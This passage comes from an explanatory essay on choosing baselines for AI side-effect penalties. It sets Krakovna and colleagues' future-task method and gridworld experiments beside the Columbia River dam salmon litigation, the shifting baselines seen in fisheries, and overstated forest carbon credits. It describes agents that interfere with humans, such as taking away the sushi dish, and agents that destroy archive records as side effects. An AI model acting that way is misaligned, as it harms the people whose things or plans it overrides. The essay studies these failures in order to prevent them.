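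The bounds come from a chain of command explained in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Models should follow the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It does not want to train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. Under the later revision that Mowshowitz described, users can also override the rule on side effects, so they set more of the bounds themselves.

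Authorization has to come from what the user asked for. The agent's technical capabilities are a much worse guide, for the same reason that a refinery's permits were a poor baseline for its emissions. But a short request leaves most possible effects unmentioned, so the frame problem arises again. The user who wanted the drafts deleted probably never considered whether the agent might also empty the trash folder.

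An agent can ask a human overseer which features of its surroundings it may change. Lindner and colleagues describe work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent learns this by choosing the most informative questions. Krakovna and colleagues consider the approach promising, but point out that somebody has to supply the list of features, which adds to the designer's work. Questions also take up the overseer's time. Nearly every action has some effect that nobody mentioned, and an agent that asked about all of them would leave much of the work to the overseer.

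A user can't authorize everything, either. The owner of a water tank can let an agent drain it, but can't give permission to drain a neighbor's tank. The neighbor isn't in the conversation to object, so a rule based only on the user's instructions needs a separate protection for other people.

### Keeping future tasks possible

The future-task method, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020, begins with a reason for caring about side effects. People may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. If it breaks a vase on the way across the room, it can't put flowers in that vase tomorrow. Instead of subtracting a penalty, the method adds a reward for being able to do an unknown later task:

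r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach a particular state of the world, and F(i) is the probability that people will want that task. The researchers gave every possible state the same probability. Vᵢ(s) = E[γᴺ] is the reachability of task i's goal state from s, where N is again the number of steps. D(s) is 1 when the present task ends and 1 − γ at every earlier step, because the method treats 1 − γ as the chance that the present task stops at that step and a new one begins.

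If the only future task is to return to the starting state, the future-task reward is just a reward for reversibility. Including other tasks lets the agent distinguish between breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire, because both are irreversible but the fire prevents far more future tasks.

### Why future tasks need a baseline

The method had no baseline at first, which gave the agent a reason to interfere. If a human eats a dish of sushi, the agent can't do any later task that involves the dish, so it does better by taking the dish away before the human can eat it.

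The paper's smallest example shows this with two states, which can stand for an uneaten and an eaten dish. Suppose the agent can hold on to the dish or let the human eat it, γ is 0.9, β is 1 and both states are equally likely as future goals. While the dish is uneaten, the agent is already at one goal and one step from the other, so the average value is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. After the human has eaten it, only one goal is reachable and the average is 0.5. Over the whole run, the agent earns 0.95 by holding on to the dish and 0.545 by letting the human eat it. The incentive to interfere disappears only if people are at least ten times as likely to want the eaten dish as the uneaten one.

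Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive with a reference agent that follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached its goal. The value of the task becomes E[γ^max(N, N′)], where N′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs. In the sushi example, the human eats the dish in the reference world, so tasks that require an uneaten dish earn nothing. Letting the human eat still earns 0.545, while holding on to the dish now earns only 0.5.

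They prove that in a world without chance events, no policy can earn more of this reward than the baseline policy. The larger of N and N′ is never less than N′, so the real agent never receives more than the reference agent would have received alone. They also show that in such a world the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline, so it gives a better justification for an existing penalty but does not replace the baseline.

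Chance events are harder to handle. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and should not break the vase in the other 90%. Its actions must therefore be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion, because averaging over all occasions gives a baseline in which the vase is 90% intact. A simulator can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside simulations.

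### The future-task experiments

The team tested the method on gridworlds. Sushi and Box were similar to the earlier versions, but this time the vase stood on the shortest path to the goal. In two new boards, boxes stood between the agent and some coins, and the quickest way to the coins left the boxes stuck against walls. The figures are average numbers of unwanted events per episode, which means interference for Sushi and side effects for the other boards:

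| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

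Adding the baseline stopped the interference and made no difference on the boards where nothing moved by itself. Like the unreachability measure, the reversibility reward failed whenever the task required an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin.

The exact method ran out of memory on the board with three coins, so the team also estimated the values with a small neural network. This version avoided about two thirds of the side effects on that board and most of them on the easier boards.

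This experiment was more realistic than the 2018 comparison of baselines in two ways. The team chose the largest β that still let the agent do its task, so they did not need a hidden score to tune it. The agent also learned the effects of the null action from its own experience instead of from a perfect simulator. Where it had never tried the null action, it assumed that nothing would change. That assumption worked on these boards but would be dangerous in a moving car.

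Krakovna and colleagues took the baseline policy as given and left its choice to later work. If an agent takes over a moving car and its baseline policy is the null action, the car crashes in the baseline. The agent then gets no credit for any future task that needs an intact car or a full cup of coffee, which is the same problem as in the winding road example.

### How much judgment people still have to supply

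Impact penalties were meant to spare designers the work of writing down everything people care about. Each alternative to inaction requires some of that work, because somebody has to decide what counts as careful driving, accepted treatment or an authorized change. The future-task method requires somebody to choose the baseline policy and the probabilities of future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning those probabilities from human feedback.

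Using inaction as the baseline also requires human judgment. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a bucket of water beside a swimming pool, where an agent can't tell whether spilling the bucket matters without knowing something about what people want the water for. Lindner and colleagues likewise argue that the existing deviation measures need some notion of value, since an impact can be good, bad or neutral.

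The need for judgment is a weaker objection to these alternatives than it first seems, because choosing a default takes much less work than listing side effects. The short instruction "follow the road" protects the coffee, a laptop on the back seat and other things the designer never thought about. The advantage is smaller for a general-purpose agent that both books flights and edits code, because each kind of work may need its own default, and the people involved may have to agree on it in advance, as parties to some contracts do.

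A mistake in a default can be more serious than a gap in a list of things to protect. Leaving vases off the list exposes only the vases, but a default in which the car crashes removes the penalty for almost any damage inside the car, and the designer may not notice until something breaks. It is therefore safer to keep the null action where idleness is harmless, as it usually is for a cleaning robot, and to write a special default only for the controls that the agent can't safely let go of.

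## Should past harm become part of the baseline?

Whatever default a designer chooses, the baseline also needs a start date. After ten hours the water tank held 70 units, 10 fewer than if the agent had drawn nothing. If the designer restarts the comparison at that point, those 10 units no longer count against the agent on its next shift. If the designer never restarts it, an agent that takes over the tank a year later is penalized for water that its predecessors used and that nobody can put back.

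Renewing the baseline therefore means earlier damage is no longer counted, while keeping the old one holds today's agent responsible for past damage it may be unable to repair. Fisheries scientists have described the first problem, and US courts have dealt with both for decades in disputes over dams.

### Three generations of fishers

Daniel Pauly, a fisheries biologist, named the first problem in a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that fisheries scientists take the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measure later changes against them. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and takes those as normal. Each generation therefore underestimates what overfishing has destroyed and sets its recovery targets too low. Pauly wanted scientists to take old anecdotes more seriously as evidence. One was about a colleague's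 grandfather, who fished for mackerel in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his nets, because nobody would buy them.

Ten years later, Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues looked for this effect by surveying three generations of Mexican fishers, 108 people in all (*Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*, 2005). Fish populations in the region had fallen steeply over 60 years. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest did. They had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common.

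Older fishers have had more years to see a species decline and more days from which to pick their best catch, which explains part of the gap. The fishers also reported their catches from memory. But neither point explains why the young fishers knew so little about the earlier abundance when people who had seen it were still alive.

An AI agent's baseline is a stored record or a formula, so it doesn't fade as memories do. Pauly's account still applies to an agent with a starting-state baseline in one respect, because the agent begins measuring when it arrives, as his scientists did.

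### Salmon and the Columbia River dams

The longest legal fight over renewed baselines concerns the Columbia River and its main tributary, the Snake, in the Pacific Northwest. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion for a Stay Pending Appeal* (2026), the federal government built the system's 14 dams between 1938 and 1975, and they supply about a third of the region's electricity. Salmon and steelhead, a sea-going trout, hatch upstream, swim to the ocean and return to spawn. KSAT's *Judge orders changes to Columbia and Snake River dam operations* (2026) reports that young salmon from the upper Snake once reached the sea in two or three days. The trip now takes them past eight dams and can last weeks, and some fish go through the turbines.

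Under the Endangered Species Act, the agencies that run the dams must consult the National Marine Fisheries Service. The Service writes a biological opinion on whether the proposed operations would jeopardize a listed species, which means appreciably reducing its chances of survival and recovery in the wild. In 2000, the Service found that the operations would jeopardize eight species unless the agencies made up for the harm, partly through hatcheries and better habitat elsewhere. A district judge rejected that opinion in 2003 because it relied on work that was not certain to happen.

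In its next opinion, in 2004, the Service concluded that operating the dams for another ten years would not jeopardize any of the 13 listed species. It had changed its method, and it did not point to any improvement in the condition of the fish.

It began by imagining a "reference operation", in which the same dams ran in the way best for the fish. It also declared that certain operations for irrigation, flood control and power were outside the agencies' discretion and therefore outside the review. It then compared the proposed operations with the reference operation. It would consider how endangered the fish already were only if the difference was appreciable.

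A comparison with the best possible regime is less strict than it sounds, because every fish that would die even under that regime became part of the baseline. Suppose 1,100 young fish set out, and the reference operation would kill 850 of them while the proposed operation would kill 900. The Service would attribute only 50 deaths to the proposal. The safe policies that experts might write for an AI agent have the same weakness as a baseline.

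### The "slow slide into oblivion"

In *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2007, amended 2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the opinion. The three-judge panel held that the Service could not use a hypothetical operation to exclude real operations from the review. The Service had admitted that it chose this approach to avoid working out exactly how much discretion the agencies had.

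The judges objected to the two-stage comparison mainly because it would allow a species to be destroyed gradually if each step was modest enough. They called this a "slow slide into oblivion" and said it was one of the things the act was meant to prevent. The Service should have added the effects of the operations to the fish's already degraded condition and asked whether the total put them in jeopardy.

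The Service feared that this would make the agencies answerable for all the earlier harm and block any federal action once a species was in trouble. The court disagreed on both points. An action jeopardizes a species only if it causes new harm. An agency can take an action that leaves a species better off, but it can't push a species from precarious survival into likely extinction or make an existing danger worse.

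Let H be the harm already in the baseline, h the harm that the action adds, and T the total harm at which the species is in jeopardy. The Service's method tested whether h was appreciable. The court's method tests whether h adds to the harm and whether H + h exceeds T. Suppose that 220 of the 1,100 fish must survive for the species to persist, so T is 880. Even with the 850 deaths left in the baseline, adding 50 brings the total to 900, which exceeds T and leaves 200 fish, 20 fewer than the species needs. The Service could still dismiss the 50 deaths as modest.

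The court noted in a footnote that the Service used the baseline only as a reference point for finding the net effect, so whether something was included in the baseline determined whether its effects counted at all. An impact penalty uses its baseline in the same way, and the agent receives no separate signal about how bad the baseline state is. But under the court's method, H remains part of the judgment, so an agency can start from present conditions without excusing what led to them.

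The 2004 opinion had also considered only survival, not recovery. The judges pointed out that a species can survive even when it has little chance of recovering. Recovery is a useful target here because it doesn't move down as the population declines. A 2016 ruling in the same case rejected the argument that a growing population was enough. A population that gains a few fish each year can still be dangerously small at the end of the period.

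### Structures and operations

The dam operators reply that building the dams is not part of the action under review, because the dams already exist and officials deciding how to run them this summer can't remove them. The Supreme Court supported part of this reasoning in 2007 in *National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife*. It accepted that the duty to avoid jeopardy covers only discretionary actions, because an agency can't prevent harm that a statute requires it to cause.

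The Ninth Circuit accepted the reply only in part, putting the dams' existence in the baseline but their operation in the action. Congress had told the agencies to control floods and sell some power, but had not specified how much power or how to control the floods. The agencies had to pursue those goals but could choose the means, so the act applied to their choices.

This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a real river. A dam is always in some state of operation, because its gates are either open or shut and the water goes over the spillway, goes through the turbines or is held back. To separate the deaths caused by the structure from those caused by running it, someone has to define what an unoperated dam does. Whoever defines a car's null action has the same problem. The Service needed some definition, but the reference operation was a poor one because it moved so many deaths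 into the baseline.

### Two cases named *American Rivers v. FERC*

Private companies and local utilities also own dams, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses them. A license lasts for decades. When it expires, FERC has to decide whether to compare the river under a new license with the river as it is or with the river as it would be if nobody had built the dam.

In *American Rivers v. FERC* (2000), conservation groups challenged new licenses for two hydroelectric projects on the McKenzie River in Oregon. They wanted the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to use the river without the projects as the baseline. The Ninth Circuit allowed the Commission to use existing conditions instead. Working out what the river was like half a century earlier would be difficult and speculative, and the Commission maintained that it could still order measures to repair older damage.

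A 2018 case of the same name had the opposite outcome. Alabama Power had obtained a 30-year license for a chain of dams on the Coosa River, where decades of damming had already harmed the fish, mussels and snails. The Fish and Wildlife Service treated the dams' continuing effects as part of the existing conditions and found no jeopardy, and the Commission concluded that the license would have no significant environmental effect. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. threw out the license. It held that both agencies had failed to account for the damage already done and for how another 30 years of operation would add to it.

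The two rulings can be reconciled despite their different results. In 2000, the court let the Commission start its comparison from the river's present condition. The 2018 case was about the agencies' use of that starting point to justify finding little further effect. They had reasoned from the river's already poor condition, although a damaged population may be less able than a healthy one to withstand the same loss.

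The practical argument from the Oregon case applies strongly to AI agents, because an inaction baseline that is never reset requires an ever longer simulation. But tracking the damage an agent has done requires only a log of past losses.

### The changing legal definition

The government has revised its definition of "environmental baseline" repeatedly since the 2008 decision. At that time, the definition was part of the one for "effects of the action". It covered the past and present impacts of all federal, state and private activities in the area, plus the expected impacts of federal projects that had been through consultation.

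The Fish and Wildlife Service and the Fisheries Service gave the baseline its own definition in a rule that took effect in October 2019, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Final Rules to Revise Endangered Species Act Regulations*. The rule defined the baseline as the condition of the species and its habitat without the consequences of the proposed action. A new sentence added to the baseline the consequences of "ongoing agency activities or existing agency facilities" that the agency has no discretion to modify. In the explanation published with the rule, the two services said that a review must still analyze all discretionary operations, including those the agency plans to leave unchanged.

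The 2024 revision was small. It replaced "consequences" with "impacts" in the new sentence, deleted "ongoing" because the word distracted from the question of discretion, and specified that the agencies and facilities were federal.

In *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Interagency Cooperation Regulations* (November 2025), the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service propose restoring the 2019 wording of that sentence and changing the opening one. They would evaluate the baseline "at the time of the proposed action" and define it as the species' "current condition" as reasonably expected without the action's consequences. They say this reflects their existing practice. In *NWHA Comments on ESA Proposed Rule*, the Northwest Hydroelectric Association supports a separate definition of the baseline but asks for further changes to it.

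The proposed sentence combines two baselines that can differ. If a river has 1,000 fish today and would have 800 in ten years without the project, the "current condition" baseline is 1,000, while the without-project baseline falls to 800. The sentence also makes it explicit that each new proposal gets a new baseline. The services would then disregard earlier harm if they looked only at the difference the new proposal makes, but not if they added the new effects to the old, as the 2008 decision requires.

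The new definition was apparently still a proposal in July 2026. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform* (2026) announced final rules on protections for threatened species and on excluding areas from critical habitat, but not the new definition. A March 2026 court ruling on the Endangered Species Act rules is more relevant to how small effects add up.

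### The Columbia case in 2026

The salmon litigation is now in its third decade. By 2016, judges had found fault with biological opinions from 2000, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2014. The Service issued another in 2020, which again found no jeopardy. The parties reached an agreement in 2023 and put the case on hold, but the federal government withdrew in June 2025 and the plaintiffs went back to court.

On February 25, 2026, Judge Michael Simon found that the 2020 opinion probably repeated the central mistake of 2004. The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Opinion and Order* (2026) explains the plaintiffs' argument with an example. Suppose a dam normally kills 1,000 fish and a new plan would reduce this to 900. If the baseline includes normal operation, the plan saves 100 fish. But if only 1,100 fish exist, killing 900 might still jeopardize the species.

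The 2020 opinion had no reference operation. The judge found that it repeated a standard sentence in 14 places saying that the baseline included whatever the agencies had no discretion to change, but never identified which activities those were. It then focused on the changes to the dams' operation, and so "silently" made the existing operations part of the baseline.

The judge also thought the Service had mishandled climate change. The Service had reasoned that deaths from warming are not an effect of the dams, because the dams don't warm the ocean. But fish weakened by warming may be more likely to die at a dam, and each death matters more when fewer fish remain. An action's effects can therefore grow while the action stays the same, and a reviewer who looks only for changes in the action will miss this.

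The U.S. Department of Justice replies that the judge misread the opinion. It cites a 20-page description of the proposed action, which includes both new and continuing operations, and says that only the existence of the dams is in the baseline. The judge's concern was whether the Service counted the deaths from continuing operations when it decided about jeopardy, and the description doesn't by itself show that it did.

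The ruling was preliminary and relied on a shortened record, but it had immediate effects. The judge ordered the agencies to spill more water over eight dams so that more young fish would avoid the turbines. The government predicts that this will raise the risk of blackouts in August from about 1.5% to 6% and cost $95 million to $100 million a year.

The parties even disagreed about the baseline for the order itself. Courts are more reluctant to grant an injunction that changes the status quo than one that preserves it. The Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Dire Situation These Species Are Facing* (2026) reports that the judge considered his order essentially the status quo, because it resembled the previous year's dam operations and the agencies had been planning to reduce the spill. The government compared it with the operating plan adopted in 2020 and called it a major change.

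*25 Years Later, Dam Salmon Case Must Stay In Trial Court* (Owens, 2026) reports that the judge also refused to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. According to The Daily World, the government appealed on March 27 and asked on April 7 for the order to be suspended during the appeal. It is unclear whether the Ninth Circuit has ruled on that request.

### How an agent's baseline absorbs damage

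The stepwise baseline resets at every action, so each loss becomes part of the baseline as soon as it has occurred. The stepwise penalty counts every loss once, however small, whereas under the 2004 biological opinion the Service could disregard any effect that was not appreciable. But the penalty does not take earlier losses into account, which seems to have several consequences. These are inferences from the formulas and the legal cases, not experimental results.

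Suppose an agent destroys ten records a day in an archive of 1,000 as a side effect of its work, and the deviation measure counts missing records. The penalty is 10β on the first day and still 10β on the hundredth, when the agent destroys the last ten records. If a day's work earns more than that, the agent has no reason to stop before the archive is empty.

A permanent baseline would capture the full loss of 1,000 records, but a simple count of lost records would still weight the last ten the same as the first ten. Giving the last ten more weight requires either a deviation measure that rises more steeply as records become scarce or a limit on the total loss. Both depend on the original number of records, which the stepwise baseline discards.

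The scaling in attainable utility preservation, which divides the penalty by the reward still available for the auxiliary goals, might help a little. If that reward falls from 10 to 5, a loss of 3 counts as 0.6 instead of 0.3, so the agent should become more cautious as its own options shrink. This protects the archive only if the auxiliary goals depend on the records. It also doesn't slow an agent that destroys a tenth of what remains at each step, because the scaled penalty is 0.1 every time.

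The Columbia ruling suggests a further problem with harm that continues by default. Suppose an agent once set up a script that deletes old logs every night. The script is like the dam, and tonight's deletion is like the dam's operation. If the agent does nothing tonight, the script runs anyway, so the stepwise baseline includes the deletion and the agent isn't penalized for allowing it. Inaction rollouts would have penalized the agent for the expected deletions when it created the script. But if an earlier agent created the script, or the designer added the penalty later, no agent receives that penalty. Under the court's rule, tonight's deletion would count as part of the present action because the agent has the power to stop it.

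### Restarts and replacements

The starting-state baseline seems better protected against forgetting past harm because it stays fixed for the agent's whole run, but this protection depends on when somebody decides a run begins. If the archive agent starts a new session each morning and uses the archive's current state as the baseline, Tuesday's baseline lacks the ten records the agent destroyed on Monday. After 100 sessions the archive is empty, although the measured deviation never exceeded ten records in any session.

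The inaction baseline would behave the same way, because a new session also restarts the simulated world in which the agent does nothing. Frequent redeployment therefore makes both baselines resemble a stepwise baseline in which each step lasts a whole session. This matters for agents built on language models, which often start afresh with each task. The problem could not have appeared in the gridworld and SafeLife experiments, because each episode began with a new or restored board, so damage never carried over.

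A designer can prevent this forgetting by storing the original record outside the agent and loading it at every restart. This raises the same dispute as relicensing old dams. Suppose a new model replaces the archive agent when 400 of the 1,000 records are gone. The new model then has a deviation of 400 from the original archive before it has done anything.

If nobody can recover the 400 records, charging the agent for them does no harm under a simple penalty, because the agent loses the same 400β whatever it does. The agencies' fear that old damage would block every new action therefore doesn't apply to this design, though it does apply to an agent with a hard limit on total damage. If the limit is 300 missing records, the new agent is already over it and may be unable to do any work. The court's rule for the dams would help here too, because it prohibits only actions that cause additional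 harm.

If the records can be recovered, the old baseline gives the newcomer a reason to restore them from a backup, which the owner would probably welcome. But the same incentive could lead an agent to flood the family's house beside the diverted stream, a danger that a renewed baseline avoids. An agent therefore needs to distinguish damage people still want repaired from changes they now rely on, and it can't do that from the age of the baseline.

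### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement over the Columbia dams would narrow considerably if the Fisheries Service listed which operations the agencies can change and estimated the deaths from each. A court could then check whether the Service had included the discretionary operations in its judgment about jeopardy. A new definition of the baseline can't replace that list, since the 2019, 2024 and 2025 versions all depend on what the agency has discretion to modify.

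An experiment could at least show how much it matters when an AI agent's baseline is renewed. A series of agents would work one after another in an environment where damage persists. Some would get a new baseline at each restart, and others would keep the original. A third group would get a new baseline for the penalty, but also a permanent record of total losses and a limit on that total. The researchers would measure what was left at the end, how much useful work the agents did, and how often they tore down something that simulated people had begun to use.

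If the combined arrangement protected the environment about as well as the permanent baseline and led to less destructive undoing, designers would not have to choose between forgiving old damage and trying to reverse it. If later agents mostly stood idle because their predecessors had used up the limit, the dam operators' complaint would apply to AI as well. The experiment could not determine what the limit should be. For salmon, the law sets a standard based on survival and recovery, but somebody would have to decide how many missing records an office can tolerate.

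## Who predicts what would have happened anyway?

A stored record shows how many files an archive has lost, but not how many it would have lost without the agent. The inaction and stepwise baselines are predictions of a situation that never occurs, so nobody can check them directly. In the early gridworld experiments, a perfect simulator made the prediction, and nobody benefited from a wrong one. In several environmental programs, the prediction has come from the party whose performance is measured against it.

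The market for forest-carbon credits offers the most evidence on what happens then. A credit stands for one metric ton of carbon dioxide removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it, and companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. Offsetting makes sense only if the credits have additionality, meaning that the benefit would not have happened anyway.

### How a forecast becomes a carbon credit

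REDD+ projects (the letters stand for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) try to stop people from clearing tropical forest, for example through patrols or support for less destructive farming. Leaving aside deductions, such as those for clearing that moves next door, a project earns:

credits = (predicted deforestation − observed deforestation) × tons of carbon dioxide per hectare

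Satellites can measure the observed deforestation, but the baseline is a prediction. Suppose a developer predicts that people will clear 1,000 hectares a year without the project, and they clear 300 with it. The project earns credits for 700 hectares. If people would have cleared only 400 hectares without the project, it saved 100, and six of every seven credits represent forest that was never going to be cleared. Raising the forecast by 100 hectares earns the developer as much as saving another 100 hectares of forest, and costs far less.

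Verra, the largest certifier, has issued more than a billion carbon credits of all kinds since 2009. Under its first rules for these projects, a developer picked a reference area thought to face similar threats, measured how fast people had cleared it in the past, and used one of several approved methods to project that rate forward. This baseline usually stayed fixed for ten years.

### Checking the forecasts against other forests

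Researchers can test such a forecast afterwards by finding similar forests that had no project. In the synthetic control method, they search for a weighted mix of unprotected sites whose past deforestation closely matches that of the project area. They then keep measuring deforestation at those sites after the project begins. If crop prices fall or the government cracks down on illegal clearing, deforestation there falls too, whereas a forecast made years earlier does not change.

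In 2020, West, Börner and colleagues applied this method to 12 projects in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*. Four had consistently less deforestation than their comparison sites. Only one of the four, Maísa, had a larger gap than the team found when it ran the same test on places without a project. Even there, nearly 40% of the credits appeared not to reflect reductions caused by the project.

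Much of the error came from events that project developers didn't control. Brazil had sharply reduced deforestation between 2004 and 2012, so baselines that continued the earlier trend were too high, and projects earned credits for the government's success. Only one project's comparison sites lost more forest than its baseline predicted. That project was on the territory of the Suruí, an Indigenous people, and its baseline came from a simulation built with local participation.

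*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) examined projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. None of these countries had a comparable national decline, so the same explanation doesn't fit. Six of 26 sites showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough public data, developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the comparison sites supported 5.5 million, or about 6%. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions.

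West and colleagues offer three explanations, which can all be true at once. Developers may have made honest forecasting errors, the ten-year rule kept outdated forecasts in use, and some developers may have inflated their baselines to sell more credits. A comparison site shows that a forecast was wrong, but not which of these explanations accounts for the error.

### The certifier's reply

Verra rejected these findings. It argued that developers choose forests under acute local threat, and that matching comparison sites on general features misses those threats. A forest beside a planned logging road may look the same on a map as one that nobody plans to log.

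Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, made a more detailed case against the six-country study. One of the co-authors sat on a Verra advisory group. Their first objection concerns the satellite data. Let D₁ and D₂ be the true deforestation at two sites of equal size, p the share of real clearing that the satellite map detects, and q the share of standing forest that it wrongly marks as cleared. The measured difference is then:

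(D₁ − D₂) · (p − q)

In dry African woodland, one study estimated p at 0.19 and q at 0.08. The measured difference is then only 11% of the real one, so a project that stopped all clearing would appear to have stopped about a tenth of it. In wet tropical forest, the mapmakers' own figures are 0.83 for p and 0.002 for q, so the measured difference is about 83% of the real one.

They also found some poor matches. A project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protected dense rainforest from a logging concession, but three of its four comparison sites were in savanna and none was in a concession. The results were also unstable. A Colombian project had 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its comparison sites, but 2,500 hectares more once the critics removed one filter from the matching procedure.

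Finally, Mitchard and colleagues found two arithmetic errors. Correcting both raised the share of justified credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, so most of the gap depends on whether the data and the matching were sound.

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, published by Swinfield, Williams and colleagues in April 2026, combined six evaluations of 44 forest carbon projects. Two of the six were by West, a co-author of the synthesis, but the others used different matching methods and in some cases different maps. Deforestation was lower than in the comparison areas in 36 of the 44 projects, but the difference was statistically significant in only 12. In total, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. Excluding nine very large projects lowered the ratio to about 4. Three projects, two in Madagascar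 and one in Peru, had claimed too little.

The team also checked the satellite objection, that public maps miss clearing the developers' own maps catch. Inside the projects, the public maps showed more deforestation than the developers' maps, with a median of 0.26% a year against 0.17%. They should have shown less if the objection were right. The team could not make the same direct check for the reference areas because the developers' documents gave no such figures for them.

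One of the six evaluations covered 52 projects and found evidence for only about 13% of the tradable credits, according to a 2025 summary by iDiv, a German biodiversity research center. The exact share of unsupported credits is still uncertain, but independent groups have found large overstatement using several methods. Verra could still be right about hidden local threats to individual forests. But to explain the whole gap, such threats would have to be several times as influential as the strongest factor researchers have measured, according to a sensitivity analysis cited by Swinfield and colleagues.

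### Where the excess came from

For 17 projects, the researchers could replace one input to the calculation at a time. The median project avoided deforestation of 0.18% of its forest a year by the independent estimate and 0.95% by the developers' estimate. The independent figure rose to 0.20% when the researchers used the developers' maps for the project areas, and to 0.64% when they also used the developers' reference areas. The reference areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest left, both of which are associated with faster clearing. In one Peruvian case, the reference area was on average 14 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare facility, and the project area was 26 hours away.

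Adjusting for the developers' maps of those reference areas brought the figure back down to 0.35%, and the team attributed the remaining rise, from 0.35% to 0.95%, to the forecasting models. This division is rough because there were so few projects. But for most projects, another approved method, or the same method with different settings, would have given a more believable answer. A developer could therefore follow every rule and still get an inflated baseline by choosing among permitted options.

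Overstatement hurt sellers too. University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reports that the voluntary carbon market has shrunk to about a quarter of the $2 billion it was worth in 2022. That leaves less money for the projects that did protect their forests.

### When a gloomier forecast earns more

Biodiversity offsets can reward the same error. A company that destroys habitat in one place may compensate by protecting habitat elsewhere. In an averted-loss offset, the benefit comes from preventing destruction that would otherwise have happened at the protected site, rather than from planting or restoring anything.

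Suppose a mine clears 100 hectares of woodland, and its owner compensates by protecting another 1,000 hectares. If the forecast is that 10% of the protected woodland would otherwise disappear, the expected saving is 100 hectares, which offsets the clearing. If the true figure is 2%, protection saves only 20 hectares, and the other 80 are lost without compensation. An owner who accepted the 2% figure would have to protect 5,000 hectares, so the more pessimistic the forecast, the less the owner has to spend.

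Maron and colleagues (2015), in *Locking in loss*, found that the rates of decline assumed in Australian offset policies were on average about five times as steep as recent rates of woody vegetation loss. They also pointed out that even with an accurate forecast, "no net loss" means no loss beyond the forecast decline. If the woodland really would have lost 100 hectares, the offset only makes up for the mine, so the region ends up with as little woodland as it would have had with neither the mine nor the offset.

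### Coal that somebody else would have mined

A party that gets credit for preventing harm benefits from a forecast that more harm would happen without its action. An agent with an impact penalty is more like a party whose own action does harm, which benefits from a forecast that others would do the same harm anyway.

*WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017) concerned the Bureau's approval of four leases in Wyoming covering about two billion tons of coal. In its environmental review, the Bureau concluded that refusing the leases would make no appreciable difference to national carbon dioxide emissions, because power plants would buy the same amount of coal from other mines. Its no-action alternative therefore assumed that about as much coal would be burned as under the proposal.

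The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found no support in the record for this perfect substitution and held that it contradicted basic supply and demand. Removing a large source of cheap coal should raise the price, and some buyers would then burn less. Suppose other mines would replace 80 of every 100 tons if the leases were denied. The leases would then add 20 tons of burned coal for every 100 tons mined. The court sent the review back but left the leases in place.

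The Bureau was wrong to assume, without evidence, that other mines would replace all of the coal. Some replacement was likely, and a reviewer who ignored it would overstate the effect of the leases. But even an accurate forecast can create a problem when several mines could each supply the missing coal, because each mine's operator could call its own share harmless.

The second case involved Fort Huachuca, an Army base in Arizona that pumps groundwater near the San Pedro River, on which protected species depend. To help offset the pumping, the Army relied on a conservation easement that barred irrigated farming on a piece of land, and federal wildlife officials credited the easement with saving the water that farming would have used. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Haaland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected that credit because the farming might never have happened. The court asked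 for "solid information" about what would have occurred without the easement.

Both courts asked for evidence specific to the prediction, such as how buyers respond to coal prices or whether anyone was likely to farm that land, but neither required certainty about what would have happened. An impact penalty has no such standard of proof. If the agent's model predicts that a vase will break anyway, the formula subtracts nothing for breaking it, however weak the reasons for the prediction.

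### Four ways to correct a biased forecast

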